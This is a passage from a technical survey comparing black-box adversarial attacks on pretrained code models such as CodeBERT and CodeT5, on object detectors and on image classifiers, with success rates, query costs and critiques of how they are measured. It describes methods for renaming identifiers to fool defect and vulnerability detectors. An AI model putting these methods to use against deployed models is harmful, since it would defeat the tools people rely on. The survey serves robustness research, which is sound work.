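MOAA changes a program only by renaming identifiers. It uses an importance score to help choose which identifier to rename, and CodeT5, a language model pre-trained on code, proposes new names that fit the surrounding program. NSGA-II then ranks the altered programs and keeps a varied set of them.

The table compares MOAA with ALERT. All six cases are classification tasks.

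| Task and victim | Success, ALERT | Success, MOAA | Queries, ALERT | Queries, MOAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 51.6% | 52.6% | 644 | 648 |
| Defect detection, GraphCodeBERT | 70.5% | 92.7% | 601 | 145 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 63.0% | 75.5% | 468 | 111 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 28.9% | 27.5% | 2,157 | 887 |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 7.8% | 25.5% | 1,128 | 1,464 |
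| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 21.5% | 20.6% | 873 | 590 |

MOAA is significantly better in three of the six cases, and ALERT is significantly better in one, clone detection on CodeBERT. The difference is not significant in the other two. MOAA leads by 8.5 percentage points on average, but most of this comes from GraphCodeBERT. On the other two victim models, its average lead is only 2.8 points.

The baseline looks sound. ALERT's success rates on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are within seven points of those in the original ALERT study.

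The query counts are less informative than they look. Zhou and colleagues count only the queries up to the first successful example, because the other attacks stop there. MOAA is meant to return a whole set of examples, and the counts leave out the queries needed to complete it. The averages also cover only successful attacks. On GraphCodeBERT, MOAA succeeded on over three times as many clone-detection inputs as ALERT did, and the additional ones were probably harder, which would raise its average.

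### Whether MOAA's gains come from the front

ALERT's examples have a significantly smaller average semantic distance than MOAA's in all six cases, even though MOAA explicitly minimises this distance and ALERT's genetic algorithm does not. With CodeBERT as the victim, the averages are 1.09 for ALERT and 1.77 for MOAA in defect detection, and 1.52 and 3.27 in clone detection.

Zhou and colleagues explain that MOAA's averages cover its whole population, including extreme examples that fool the model thoroughly but differ a lot from the original. For defect detection, they also compare the best value in each of MOAA's sets with the baselines' averages, and MOAA is clearly ahead on every objective. But the lowest loss, the smallest distance and the lowest modification rate may come from three different programs. It would be fairer to count how often one of MOAA's examples dominates ALERT's example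 for the same input.

An ablation tested two other parts of MOAA. Zhou and colleagues built three weaker versions:

- plain NSGA-II, which picks variables at random and takes new names from ALERT's lists;
- the same version with importance scores to choose the variables;
- MOAA with CodeT5's names but a random choice of variables.

Full MOAA had higher success rates and used fewer queries than all three ablated versions. But every version uses NSGA-II, so the ablation doesn't test whether several objectives work better than one. An ordinary genetic algorithm with importance scores and CodeT5's names might do just as well.

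One of the paper's examples suggests that the choice of candidate names matters a great deal. In the C function that contains `++queue->size`, the greedy attack renamed `queue`, `size`, `p_data` and `p_new`, and the victim still gave the correct label. MOAA succeeded by renaming only `queue`, to `p_list`. The greedy attack tries every name on a variable's list, so it would probably have found this solution if its list for `queue` had included `p_list`.

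MOAA also attacks models that translate code. Under the half-score rule, its success rate was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than ALERT's for all three victim models, in both directions between Java and C#. It also changed more of each program. For translation from C# to Java, MOAA altered an average of 13% to 15% of the tokens, compared with about 9% for ALERT, even though a low modification rate was one of its objectives. Some of its higher success rate may be due to these larger changes.

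### Changes far from the object

The Butterfly Effect Attack looks for small changes in one part of an image that cause a detector to make mistakes in another part. Doan and colleagues use NSGA-II with three objectives:

- The L2 norm of the perturbation should be small.
- The overlap between the detector's old and new boxes should be small.
- The distance between the altered pixels and the objects should be large.

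For the second objective, the attack takes each box from the clean image and finds the new box of the same class with the highest IoU. The score is the average of these IoU values. If an image has two cars, and the attack makes one vanish and shrinks the other's box to an IoU of 0.6, the score is (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3. An unchanged output gives 1. The attack also made the detector report some objects that weren't there, but these don't affect the score.

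For the third objective, the attack multiplies the change in each pixel by the distance to the centre of the nearest object, then averages over the altered pixels. Pixels inside or just outside a box are supposed to count as a penalty. The published pseudocode reverses the sign twice, which would turn the penalty into a reward, but the aim is clear from the text. A strong change far from an object scores better than a faint one in the same place, so the third objective conflicts with the first by design.

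The search starts with 100 random noise patterns and one that leaves the image unchanged. It then runs for 100 iterations with a population of 101, or about 10,000 candidates per image.

Doan and colleagues trained 25 copies of YOLOv5 and 25 of DETR with different random seeds and tested each on 16 KITTI images. For this comparison, they allowed changes only in the right half of the image and looked at the effect on the left. DETR was generally easier to disrupt, since smaller perturbations caused larger errors. On one image, faint noise on the right shrank DETR's box around a car on the left, while YOLOv5's output changed little even with clearly visible noise.

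In other images, the detector stopped detecting bicycles in the untouched half or reported a person who was not there. Some changes were improvements, such as when the detector found an object it had missed before.

Doan and colleagues think DETR is more vulnerable because its attention mechanism connects any two regions of the image directly. They did not test this explanation, and the two detectors differ in many other ways. The finding that distant pixels matter does fit Navaratnarajah and colleagues' results.

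The study gives no success rates and has no baseline such as random noise or a single-objective search. It shows that these errors exist, but not that finding them requires NSGA-II.

### Do the objectives really conflict?

A front is needed only if making an example more effective can make it less natural. Otherwise, one candidate could be the best on every objective. Zhou and colleagues argue that the limits on an edit can conflict with the aim of fooling the model. As evidence, they report correlations between MOAA's three objectives on three classification tasks. MOAA minimizes all three, so a negative correlation indicates a conflict.

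| Task and victim | Loss and semantic distance | Loss and modification rate | Semantic distance and modification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | −0.38 | −0.53 | 0.58 |
| Defect detection, GraphCodeBERT | −0.46 | −0.77 | 0.58 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | −0.35 | −0.66 | 0.62 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | −0.32 | −0.48 | 0.71 |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | −0.14 | −0.19 | 0.72 |
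| Clone detection, CodeT5 | −0.55 | −0.62 | 0.74 |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | −0.11 | −0.25 | 0.54 |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.52 |
| Authorship, CodeT5 | −0.07 | −0.28 | 0.70 |

The table follows the layout of the paper's plots. The paper's text instead describes the positive correlation as being between loss and semantic distance, and a negative one as being between semantic distance and modification rate. That is probably a mistake, because it would mean that changing more of a program tends to keep it closer to the original.

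On this reading, fooling the model conflicts with keeping the change small. The conflict is clear in defect detection but weak in authorship attribution, where some correlations are close to zero. The two measures of size mostly agree, so MOAA might lose little by dropping one. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, 2025) makes a related point about image classifiers, where some attack objectives support each other and fewer can be enough.

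The negative correlations may also exaggerate the conflict between objectives. If the data come from MOAA's evolved sets, NSGA-II has already removed most dominated candidates, so a remaining candidate that is better on one objective is usually worse on another. This tends to produce negative correlations even between objectives that are unrelated across all possible edits. A random sample of renamed programs would be a better test.

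TM-EVO's results show that the objectives often don't conflict until late in a search. It fooled the same detectors on the same images as EvoAttack with 60.8% fewer changed pixels, and on Faster R-CNN the L2 norm fell too. EvoAttack's examples for that detector were therefore well short of the Pareto front, where improving one objective worsens another, and the attacker could still improve on several at once.

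The conflict was clear in Applis and colleagues' attack on code2vec, where the loss in F1 was nearly proportional to the number of edits. Small and large sets of edits could all survive on a Pareto front, because none dominates another. But an attacker would learn little more from a nearly straight front than that each additional edit does about the same damage.

### What a front costs and who needs one

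Strike, the 2026 attack by Duan and colleagues, stops as soon as one version fools the model, which is enough for an attacker who needs a single working example. It tries inserting dead code, rewriting control structures, reordering statements and changing names, in that order. Its search minimises a single score, either the model's confidence in the correct label or, for summaries, BLEU. It uses similarity to the original as a filter, ranking the rewritten blocks by similarity and testing only the top ones. Duan and colleagues compared Strike with ALERT and three other attacks, but not with MOAA.

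Searching for a Pareto front also keeps improving objectives that are already good enough. If the label flips at a confidence of 0.5, lowering the confidence from 0.45 to 0.20 makes no difference to an attacker who only needs the wrong label, but NSGA-II still rewards it. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* identifies this as a weakness of simply applying multi-objective methods to attacks.

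If the first successful example is too conspicuous, the attacker can then undo the changes it doesn't need. In a program with eight renamed variables, restoring the original names one at a time takes eight queries and shows which renamings were unnecessary. The result may not be the best possible compromise, but eight queries is far fewer than the roughly 10,000 candidates that the Butterfly Effect Attack tests per image.

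A front is more useful to a tester, who wants to know how a model fails and not just whether it can. Suppose that changing 4% of the tokens is enough to flip one model's label, while another model withstands changes of up to 12%. The attack could still succeed 100% of the time on both models, so the difference would appear in the fronts but not in the success rates. Doan and colleagues compare DETR with YOLOv5 in this way, using their fronts. With a weighted sum, a tester would have to repeat the search for each set of weights and might get the same compromise several times.

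Developers may also want many examples for retraining. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a multi-objective generator called MIST to produce training samples for a model that recognises machine-written code. MIST changes the code's names and structure.

For both purposes, the examples should expose different weaknesses, but NSGA-II does not guarantee this because its crowding distance compares only the programs' scores, not their code. If renaming `buf` and renaming `len` lead to the same confidence, semantic distance and modification rate, NSGA-II treats the two programs as near-duplicates and may discard one, even though each reveals a different flaw in the model. A tester could add a measure of how much the programs differ, or keep every successful example the search finds, which takes no extra queries.

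## Cost and success compared with attacks on classifiers

Published attacks on object detectors and code models mostly use between about a hundred and several thousand queries per input, much like attacks on image classifiers. But researchers count queries differently and give up at different points, so attacks with similar reported counts can take very different amounts of work.

### GenAttack

GenAttack, the 2018 genetic algorithm behind the toy example, is a targeted attack. Alzantot and colleagues picked a random wrong label for each image, and only that label counted as success. Its fitness is

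log(probability of the target label) − log(sum of the probabilities of all other labels).

The logarithms help because the target label usually starts with a probability close to zero. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.70 to the fitness, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 adds only 0.04.

The population has just six candidates. In a trial on 20 images, larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries.

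| Images | Values per image | L-infinity limit | Query budget | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.30 | 100,000 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 3,072 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet, basic GenAttack | 268,203 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 97,493 |
| ImageNet, full GenAttack | 268,203 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 11,081 |

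An ImageNet photo has 87 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photo, and the basic attack needed 121 times as many queries to attack it. Two changes together cut the number of queries by 89%. The full version evolves its noise on a smaller grid, apparently 96 × 96, and enlarges it to fit the image, so each noise value covers a block of about 3 × 3 pixels. It also makes mutations rarer and smaller whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations. In a separate test, Alzantot and colleagues found that a gradually falling mutation rate worked better than fixed rates.

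The GenAttack paper reports that its attack needs a median of 237 times fewer queries on ImageNet than ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates gradients by changing one value at a time. The medians include only successful attacks, which covered all 100 images for GenAttack but only 18 for ZOO. GenAttack needed 15% and 25% fewer queries than two newer attacks that estimate gradients, which needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries.

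### Attacks that change few pixels

*Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) presents SA-MOO, an attack that limits the number of changed pixels rather than the size of each change. It may alter up to 24 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and 150 in an ImageNet image. It leaves each colour value unchanged or sets it to its minimum or maximum.

SA-MOO has two objectives, fooling the classifier and keeping the L2 norm small, but it ranks them in a fixed order:

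- A candidate that fools the classifier beats one that doesn't.
- If both fool it, the one with the smaller L2 norm wins.
- If neither does, the one closer to fooling it wins.

This avoids a weakness of ordinary Pareto ranking, which protects nearly unchanged images that fool nothing. SA-MOO keeps only two candidates, so one such image would take up half the population. With 5,000 queries per image, SA-MOO fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on 97.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 86.3% for the same attack with ordinary ranking. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1,000 queries, the rates were 86.5% and 9.0%. (Two captions in the paper appear to swap the halves of their tables. The CIFAR-10 figures given here follow the text.)

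Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023), in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, set no limit on how much the image can change. Each candidate is a list of pixels to alter, with a new colour for each. In every generation, the search adds pixels to a list, deletes one, or adjusts colours by differential evolution. The Pixel-SOO version searches only for a change of label, while Pixel-MOO also minimises the number of altered pixels.

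The attacks on the classifier VGG16 used 50 ImageNet images, with ten runs per image and a population of 20 for up to 400 generations. Pixel-SOO succeeded in every run. It needed 32 generations on average, or about 640 queries, and changed 67 of the 50,176 pixels. Pixel-MOO changed 54 pixels but needed 90 generations, or about 1,800 queries, almost three times as many as Pixel-SOO, and some of its runs failed.

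The choice of images probably helped both versions. Bartlett and colleagues used only images that VGG19, a closely related network, classified correctly with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, because they expected more confident predictions to be harder to change. Even within this narrow range, the typical number of generations Pixel-SOO needed varied from four for the easiest image to 94 for the hardest.

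A larger study, *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024), compared five versions on 150 images and five classifiers, with up to 600 generations. The single-objective version again had the highest success rate, while the NSGA-II version changed the fewest pixels. The MOEA/D version also succeeded often but changed far more of the image.

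They then cleaned up the finished examples by moving one altered pixel at a time back towards its original colour, as long as the label stayed wrong. For one photo of a spaniel, this had the following effect:

| Version | Pixels changed before | Pixels changed after | Clean-up rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objective | 28 | 3 | 85 |
| NSGA-II | 16 | 2 | 47 |
| MOEA/D | 6,098 | 3 | 7,739 |

Each round needs at least one query, so an attack that finds a rough solution quickly can need extra queries later to refine it. But the single-objective version ended within one pixel of NSGA-II after only 38 more rounds. This result comes from one image, but it suggests that an attacker can search for any wrong label first and refine the solution afterwards.

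Success rates can be much lower when the search is limited to realistic images. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolved the list of numbers from which a generative network generates an image. Their highest success rates were 35% for handwritten digits and 75% for pictures of objects.

### Query counts from 2025 and 2026

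Many recent attacks on classifiers use methods other than evolution, and some need far fewer queries than GenAttack did. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) states that strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks take thousands.

RLAB, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, averaged 178 queries on ResNet-50 and 180 on Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that GenAttack was tested on. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports that it succeeded on every image. Some of the attacks it was compared with needed over 1,100 queries, but the comparison slightly favours RLAB. RLAB could change pixels a little more, and the other attacks had a budget of 10,000 queries to RLAB's 3,500, so their averages could include slower successes.

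Attacks need more queries when the limit on the noise is stricter. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports an average of 1,997 queries, with a maximum of 20,000 allowed, under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, about a third of GenAttack's 0.05. The attack uses a surrogate model to decide which pixels to try first. Trying them in random order took 2,220 queries, so the surrogate reduced the number by only about 10%.

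For label-only attacks, a good starting point can matter more. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes starting such an attack from a perturbation prepared with CLIP, a public model that links images and text. The average fell from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed 12 or fewer. The other half must therefore have averaged about 4,700. Neither the median, which is very low, nor the mean, which is moderate, describes a typical image well.

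Other studies fix the query budget in advance and compare what each attack achieves within it. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), for example, allows 360 or 720 queries per image.

### The three kinds of victim side by side

The table lists some of these results alongside those for detectors and code models. GARSDC and PRFA are Liang and colleagues' attacks on detectors, and MOAA is the multi-objective renaming attack on code models.

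| Attack and victim | Success means | Limit on the change | Query budget | Mean queries | Result | Failures in the average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack, Inception-v3 | Chosen wrong label | L-infinity 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 11,081 (median) | 100% | None failed |
| SA-MOO, ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 150 pixels | 5,000 | 5,000 (always spent) | 97.6% | Yes |
| Pixel-SOO, VGG16 | Any wrong label | None | 8,000* | 640* | 100% | None failed |
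| PRFA, Faster R-CNN | Lower mAP | L-infinity 0.05 | 4,000 | 3,331 | mAP 0.51 to 0.21 | Yes, at 4,000 |
| GARSDC, ATSS | Lower mAP | L-infinity 0.05 | 4,000 | 1,837 | mAP 0.54 to 0.04 | Yes, at 4,000 |
| GARSDC, DetectoRS | Lower mAP | L-infinity 0.05 | 4,000 | 2,938 | mAP 0.61 to 0.28 | Yes, at 4,000 |
| MOAA, CodeT5, defect detection | Any wrong label | Renaming only | Not listed | 111 | 75.5% | No |
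| MOAA, CodeT5, Java to C# | Score below half | Renaming only | Not listed | 708 | 36.7% | No |

\* Estimated as 20 queries per generation.

The table does not establish that code models take the least effort to attack or that GenAttack is the least efficient method, though it seems to show both.

### Why the rows cannot be ranked

How a study counts failures can be enough to reverse a ranking. For example, an attack might need 500 queries to succeed on each of six inputs and 20,000 on each of four others.

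| Budget | Success | Mean over successes | Mean with failures counted at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 60% | 500 | 1,900 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 8,300 | 8,300 |

Both rows describe the same attack, but a larger query budget makes it appear to need almost 17 times as many queries when the average covers only successful attacks. *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* reports this kind of average for MOAA, as Alzantot and colleagues do for GenAttack. The detector studies also include images on which the search ran out of queries in their averages.

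A fairer figure is the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, divided by the number of successes. In the example with a budget of 4,000, that is 19,000 / 6, or about 3,170 queries per adversarial example. For code, this figure can be much higher than the average over successful attacks alone. When MOAA succeeded against CodeT5, it used an average of 111 queries in defect detection and 590 in clone detection, about five times as many. But it succeeded on 75.5% of inputs in the first task and only 20.6% in the second. If every failure had used 1,000 queries, MOAA would have needed about 435 queries per success in defect detection and 4,440 in clone detection, about ten times as many.

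The attacks also define success differently. GenAttack must produce one particular label out of 1,000, while SA-MOO and Pixel-SOO can produce any of the 999 wrong ones. When Williams and Li tested SA-MOO against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks, it succeeded in 84.4% of untargeted attacks but only 44.2% of targeted ones with the same budget.

An attacker who wants a detector to miss everything has to hide several objects at once. The CMA-ES attack on detectors hid one chosen object in 86% of cases and all objects in 74%. Objects in the same image tend to vanish together. If an attack instead hid each object independently with a probability of 90%, it would clear an image with seven objects only 48% of the time.

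GenAttack's results show that image size matters too. The detector images have more than two million values each, over seven times as many as the ImageNet images used to test GenAttack. GARSDC's query count also leaves out its preparatory work on surrogate models.

A query to a detector also usually takes more computing than a query to a classifier. A detector image with two million values is about 13 times as large as the 224 × 224 colour images that VGG16 takes. A convolutional network repeats the same calculations across the whole image, so the same backbone would do about 13 times as much work on the larger image. At that rate, 4,000 detector queries would take as much computing as about 53,000 classifier queries, before counting the parts of the detector that predict boxes. Models that write text also take more computing per query than models that return a label, because they produce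 their output one piece at a time.

Whether this matters depends on who is running the search. A developer testing a model on their own hardware cares about computing time, while an attacker using a cloud service cares about the price per request and how many requests they can send before the service detects unusual activity.

The number of search steps doesn't reliably indicate the number of queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that producing one new candidate may take several queries. The number of generations doesn't reliably indicate running time either. In the 2024 study by Bartlett and colleagues, the MOEA/D version needed fewer generations than the other multi-objective versions but took a long time to run because each generation was slower.

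Copying figures from other papers introduces all these differences. *STROKE* (2026), which describes an attack that covers small parts of an image, labels one of its comparisons as using published figures that are not fully matched. It also reports a comparison in which every attack ran on the same images and hardware, with queries counted the same way.

### One algorithm on ten code tasks

MOAA's appendix avoids many of these problems. It reports results for one algorithm against the same three pre-trained models on both classification and generation tasks, and counts queries the same way throughout. The table gives the results for CodeT5, and its last column gives the range of success rates across CodeT5, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

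| Task | Output | Success, CodeT5 | Mean queries, CodeT5 | Success, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Label | 75.5% | 111 | 52.6–92.7% |
| Clone detection | Label | 20.6% | 590 | 20.6–27.5% |
| Authorship attribution | Label | 93.5% | 411 | 55.7–93.5% |
| Translation, Java to C# | Code | 36.7% | 708 | 32.7–37.3% |
| Translation, C# to Java | Code | 46.4% | 636 | 42.1–46.4% |
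| Summaries, Go | Text | 95.5% | 909 | 91.2–95.5% |
| Summaries, Java | Text | 90.5% | 1,099 | 90.5–91.7% |
| Summaries, JavaScript | Text | 93.1% | 244 | 88.8–94.5% |
| Summaries, Python | Text | 65.1% | 544 | 50.4–65.1% |
| Summaries, Ruby | Text | 94.5% | 1,402 | 89.4–94.5% |

The type of output does not predict how hard a task is to attack. On CodeT5, attack success rates range from 20.6% to 93.5% for tasks with label outputs and from 36.7% to 95.5% for tasks with written outputs. Clone detection is the hardest task to attack on all three models, although it has only two possible answers. Authorship attribution, with 70 possible authors in the dataset, is among the easiest to attack on CodeT5.

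Attacks with similar success rates can need very different numbers of queries. MOAA succeeded about equally often on Ruby and JavaScript summaries, but on CodeT5 it needed nearly six times as many queries for Ruby. On the other two models, it needed about the same number for both languages, so the difference does not seem to come from the languages.

Zhou and colleagues also ran ALERT on all ten tasks. On CodeT5, MOAA and ALERT had their lowest success rates on the same five tasks, in the same order, from defect detection down to clone detection. This suggests that the differences in success rate come more from the tasks, the trained models and the success criteria than from the search method.

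The half-score rule probably explains part of the gap between summaries and translations. Attacks on summaries meet it easily because summaries tend to start with a low BLEU score. Translations start much higher, and if the score is CodeBLEU, a renaming attack has to disrupt the structure of the translated program to halve the score.

This doesn't explain the Python summaries, which had the same criterion as the others. On CodeT5, MOAA's renaming changed about 20% of the tokens in Python and 14% in Ruby, but it still succeeded much less often in Python.

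The accuracy of the attacked models probably explains part of the difference in attack success between the classification tasks, since the clone detectors in the ALERT study were far more accurate than the defect detectors. Developers train a separate copy of a pre-trained network for each task, so the same network can be easy to attack in one task and hard to attack in another.

### A matching test for images

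The equivalent experiment for images would use a classifier and a detector built on the same backbone, such as a ResNet-50 classifier and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The same evolutionary attack would run on both, with the same photos and the same limits on noise and queries. To keep the goals comparable, each photo should contain a single object, and success should mean that the model no longer outputs the object's correct label. Adding photos with more objects would show how many of the extra queries come from having to fool the detector on several objects.

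Square Attack allows a rough comparison between classifiers and detectors, although it is a random search and the results come from separate studies. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that it has a high success rate on classifiers after a few dozen queries. When Liang and colleagues adapted it to six detectors, it used between 3,502 and 3,957 of its 4,000 queries on average, and mAP was still between 0.21 and 0.45 after the attack. This difference does not show that a detector's backbone is harder to fool than a classifier's, because the detector images were larger and usually contained several objects, and the attack had to lower mAP instead of changing one label.

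## Evolutionary search compared with other search methods

An attack on a code model combines a set of permitted edits with a search that chooses among them, so when one attack beats another, either part could be responsible. Attacks on detectors have the same problem, because a good starting perturbation can matter more than the search that follows it. Evolutionary search is worth using only if it beats a simpler search with the same edits and query limit, but many published comparisons change the edits or the query limit along with the search.

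### Five attacks on the same code models

Du and colleagues ran five black-box attacks against three pre-trained models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. They trained each model for clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation, and used 4,000 programs per task, skipping any that the model already misclassified. The study took more than 100 million queries.

Two of the attacks are MHM, the random walk over variable names, and ALERT, which adds a genetic algorithm to a greedy pass. The other three are simpler:

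- WIR-Random ranks variables by importance, much as ALERT does, and renames them in that order, trying random names for each.
- ACCENT also goes through the variables once, but tries names whose vectors are similar to the original's.
- StyleTransfer makes up to 500 versions of a program with structural edits, such as exchanging loops or adding dead code.

The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and task. The last column is the mean number of queries divided by the success rate.

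| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Run time (minutes) | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 57.8% | 1,614 | 4.4 | about 2,800 |
| WIR-Random | 38.8% | 213 | 0.5 | about 550 |
| ACCENT | 36.4% | 160 | 2.8 | about 440 |
| ALERT | 20.3% | 1,946 | 4.3 | about 9,600 |
| StyleTransfer | 12.1% | 446 | 14.7 | about 3,700 |

ALERT, the only attack here with an evolutionary stage, needed about 17 times as many queries per success as WIR-Random. Its genetic stage uses most of its queries on the hardest inputs and often fails on those too. StyleTransfer used far fewer queries than MHM but took over three times as long, because rewriting the code is slow.

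Du and colleagues conclude that more successful attacks generally need more queries. Their averages don't clearly show this. ALERT used the most queries but ranked fourth in success, while ACCENT and WIR-Random both ranked higher with about a tenth as many queries.

The ranking for naturalness is almost the reverse of the one for success. MHM and WIR-Random changed the most variables and produced the programs least similar to the originals. ALERT had the best averages for the share of variables changed, code similarity and edit distance, while ACCENT changed the smallest share of tokens. These automatic measures have the weaknesses described earlier. Du and colleagues suggest that random names may succeed because they produce code unlike anything in the model's training data. If so, MHM's high success rate is due more to its names than to its random walk.

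### How much the names matter

The ALERT study and Du and colleagues used the same dataset for clone detection on CodeBERT, so their results can be roughly compared. When MHM was limited to ALERT's natural names, it succeeded on 20% of inputs, compared with 28% for ALERT. With its own random names, MHM succeeded on 47%.

ALERT's rate also changed, from 28% to 14%, although its names and search were supposed to be the same. On this dataset and model, Zhang and colleagues measured 29% for ALERT, and Sun and colleagues 23%. The study of five attacks may therefore understate ALERT's rate, at least on this task.

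BeamAttack, by Du and colleagues, takes its replacement names from context, as ALERT does, but it groups variables by the kind of statement they appear in and starts with the most vulnerable group. When Du and colleagues limited MHM to three renamings, changing variables in `for` statements fooled the clone detector in 26% of cases, compared with 11% for `return` statements. BeamAttack therefore starts with `for` statements when attacking clone detection.

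It then uses beam search, which keeps the best two, three or five versions of the program at each step, depending on the task, and extends each of them. This is close to an evolutionary search with a tiny population and no crossover.

BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. On average, its success rate was 20.85% higher in relative terms, and it used 12% fewer queries and changed about a quarter fewer variables. Some of the differences in success rate were very small. On one vulnerability dataset with CodeBERT, the rates were 0.17% and 0.14%, a difference of about one program.

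This result shows that an attack can beat ALERT with equally natural names and no genetic algorithm. It does not isolate the effect of the search algorithm, because BeamAttack also updates its lists of names as the program changes. BeamAttack also relies on the earlier attacks to know which statements are vulnerable, and the query counts leave out that preparation.

### RNNS: following a direction between names

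RNNS (representation nearest neighbor search), the attack by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a large pool of variable names collected from public code. A network separate from the victim model turns these names into vectors, so the attacker doesn't need to know which pre-trained model the victim uses.

RNNS first tries 16 short, fixed names in place of each variable. It attacks the variables in order of how much these trials made the victim's probabilities vary. For each variable, it then repeats these steps up to six times:

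1. It calculates the step from the previous best name to the current best name.
2. It blends this step with earlier ones, giving the new step a weight of 0.2.
3. It adds the blended step to the current name's vector, which gives a point where a better name might be.
4. It queries the victim with the 60 permitted names closest to that point.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, with `buf` at (1.0, 2.0) and `data` at (2.0, 3.0), and `data` lowers the victim's confidence. The step from `buf` to `data` is (1.0, 1.0). There are no earlier steps, so the blended step is 0.2 × (1.0, 1.0) = (0.2, 0.2), and RNNS next searches near (2.2, 3.2). If the best name there is `chunk`, at (2.4, 3.2), the new step is (0.4, 0.2). The blended step becomes 0.8 × (0.2, 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.4, 0.2) = (0.24, 0.20), so RNNS next searches near (2.64, 3.40).

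Each new name must stay close to the original in the vector space and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters. Even with these limits, six rounds of 60 names can take 360 queries for one variable, compared with 30 in ALERT's greedy pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested RNNS on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each trained for six classification tasks. RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 victim models. On average, it succeeded on 68% of inputs with 734 queries, while ALERT succeeded on 50% with 1,021. RNNS used fewer queries than ALERT on 13 of the models. It also renamed fewer variables per successful attack, about 3.6 compared with 6.0 for ALERT.

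The pool of names again accounts for part of the result. When Zhang and colleagues removed both limits on the names and left the search unchanged, success in authorship attribution on CodeBERT rose from 73% to 92%, and the number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448. (Their text gives the largest gain as 8.35%, but their table shows 18.35 points for this case.)

### ITGen: learning from failed attempts

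A genetic algorithm discards low-scoring candidates and makes no further use of their results. Bayesian optimisation keeps every result and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested candidates and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests a candidate that is likely to score well or whose result would greatly improve the model.

*Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) applies this to code. Its attack, ITGen, represents each altered program as a string of bits. In a simple scheme of this kind, each bit could stand for one possible renaming. Suppose `buf` can become `data` or `chunk`, and `len` can become `size` or `count`, which takes four bits. The attacker tries 1000 (`data` alone), 0100 (`chunk` alone) and 0010 (`size` alone), and the victim model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.75, 0.89 and 0.80 respectively.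 None of these queries fools the model, but the drops in confidence suggest that 1010 (`data` and `size`) is a better next query than 0110 (`chunk` and `size`).

Huang and colleagues report that, across nine code models and on both understanding and generation tasks, ITGen's average success rate was 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than BeamAttack's. If these gains are relative, a 40% success rate for ALERT would correspond to about 59% for ITGen, and BeamAttack's average rate would be about 13% lower than ALERT's. But BeamAttack won every comparison in the study by Du and colleagues, so the rankings of these attacks evidently depend on the victim models and settings.

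In the four-bit example, the model's prediction for 1010 is correct only if the effects of the two renamings roughly add up. But in the earlier ALERT example, `chunk` did little alone and worked well with `size`. A search needs to test some combinations before a statistical model can learn such an interaction.

### Attention as a guide

*AACEGEN*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes an attack that uses the victim model's attention to decide where to edit. It starts with the parts that most affect the prediction and applies edits from a library covering many kinds of code element. It limits the number of edits to keep the change small.

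The attack, usually written AaceGEN, outperformed three baselines on nine combinations of task and model. It did less well in tests by Jung and colleagues, where AaceGEN and ALERT were among the attacks that mostly stayed below 40%. An attacker who sees only a model's outputs cannot read its attention weights and would have to take them from a surrogate model.

Sun and colleagues' AdvSel adds an attention filter to an existing attack. It runs all candidates through the first half of the victim model's layers and ranks them by how far the attention has shifted. It also ranks them with a small classifier, trained on those layers, that estimates whether the correct label is becoming less likely. AdvSel combines the two rankings and runs only the better half of the candidates through the remaining layers.

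The table averages the results over five models and four classification tasks. All three attacks tried 30 names per variable.

| Attack | Success alone | Queries alone | Success with AdvSel | Queries with AdvSel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 53.1% | 771 | 52.4% | 417 |
| WIR-Random | 57.8% | 153 | 57.1% | 98 |
| RNNS | 65.9% | 566 | 65.3% | 336 |

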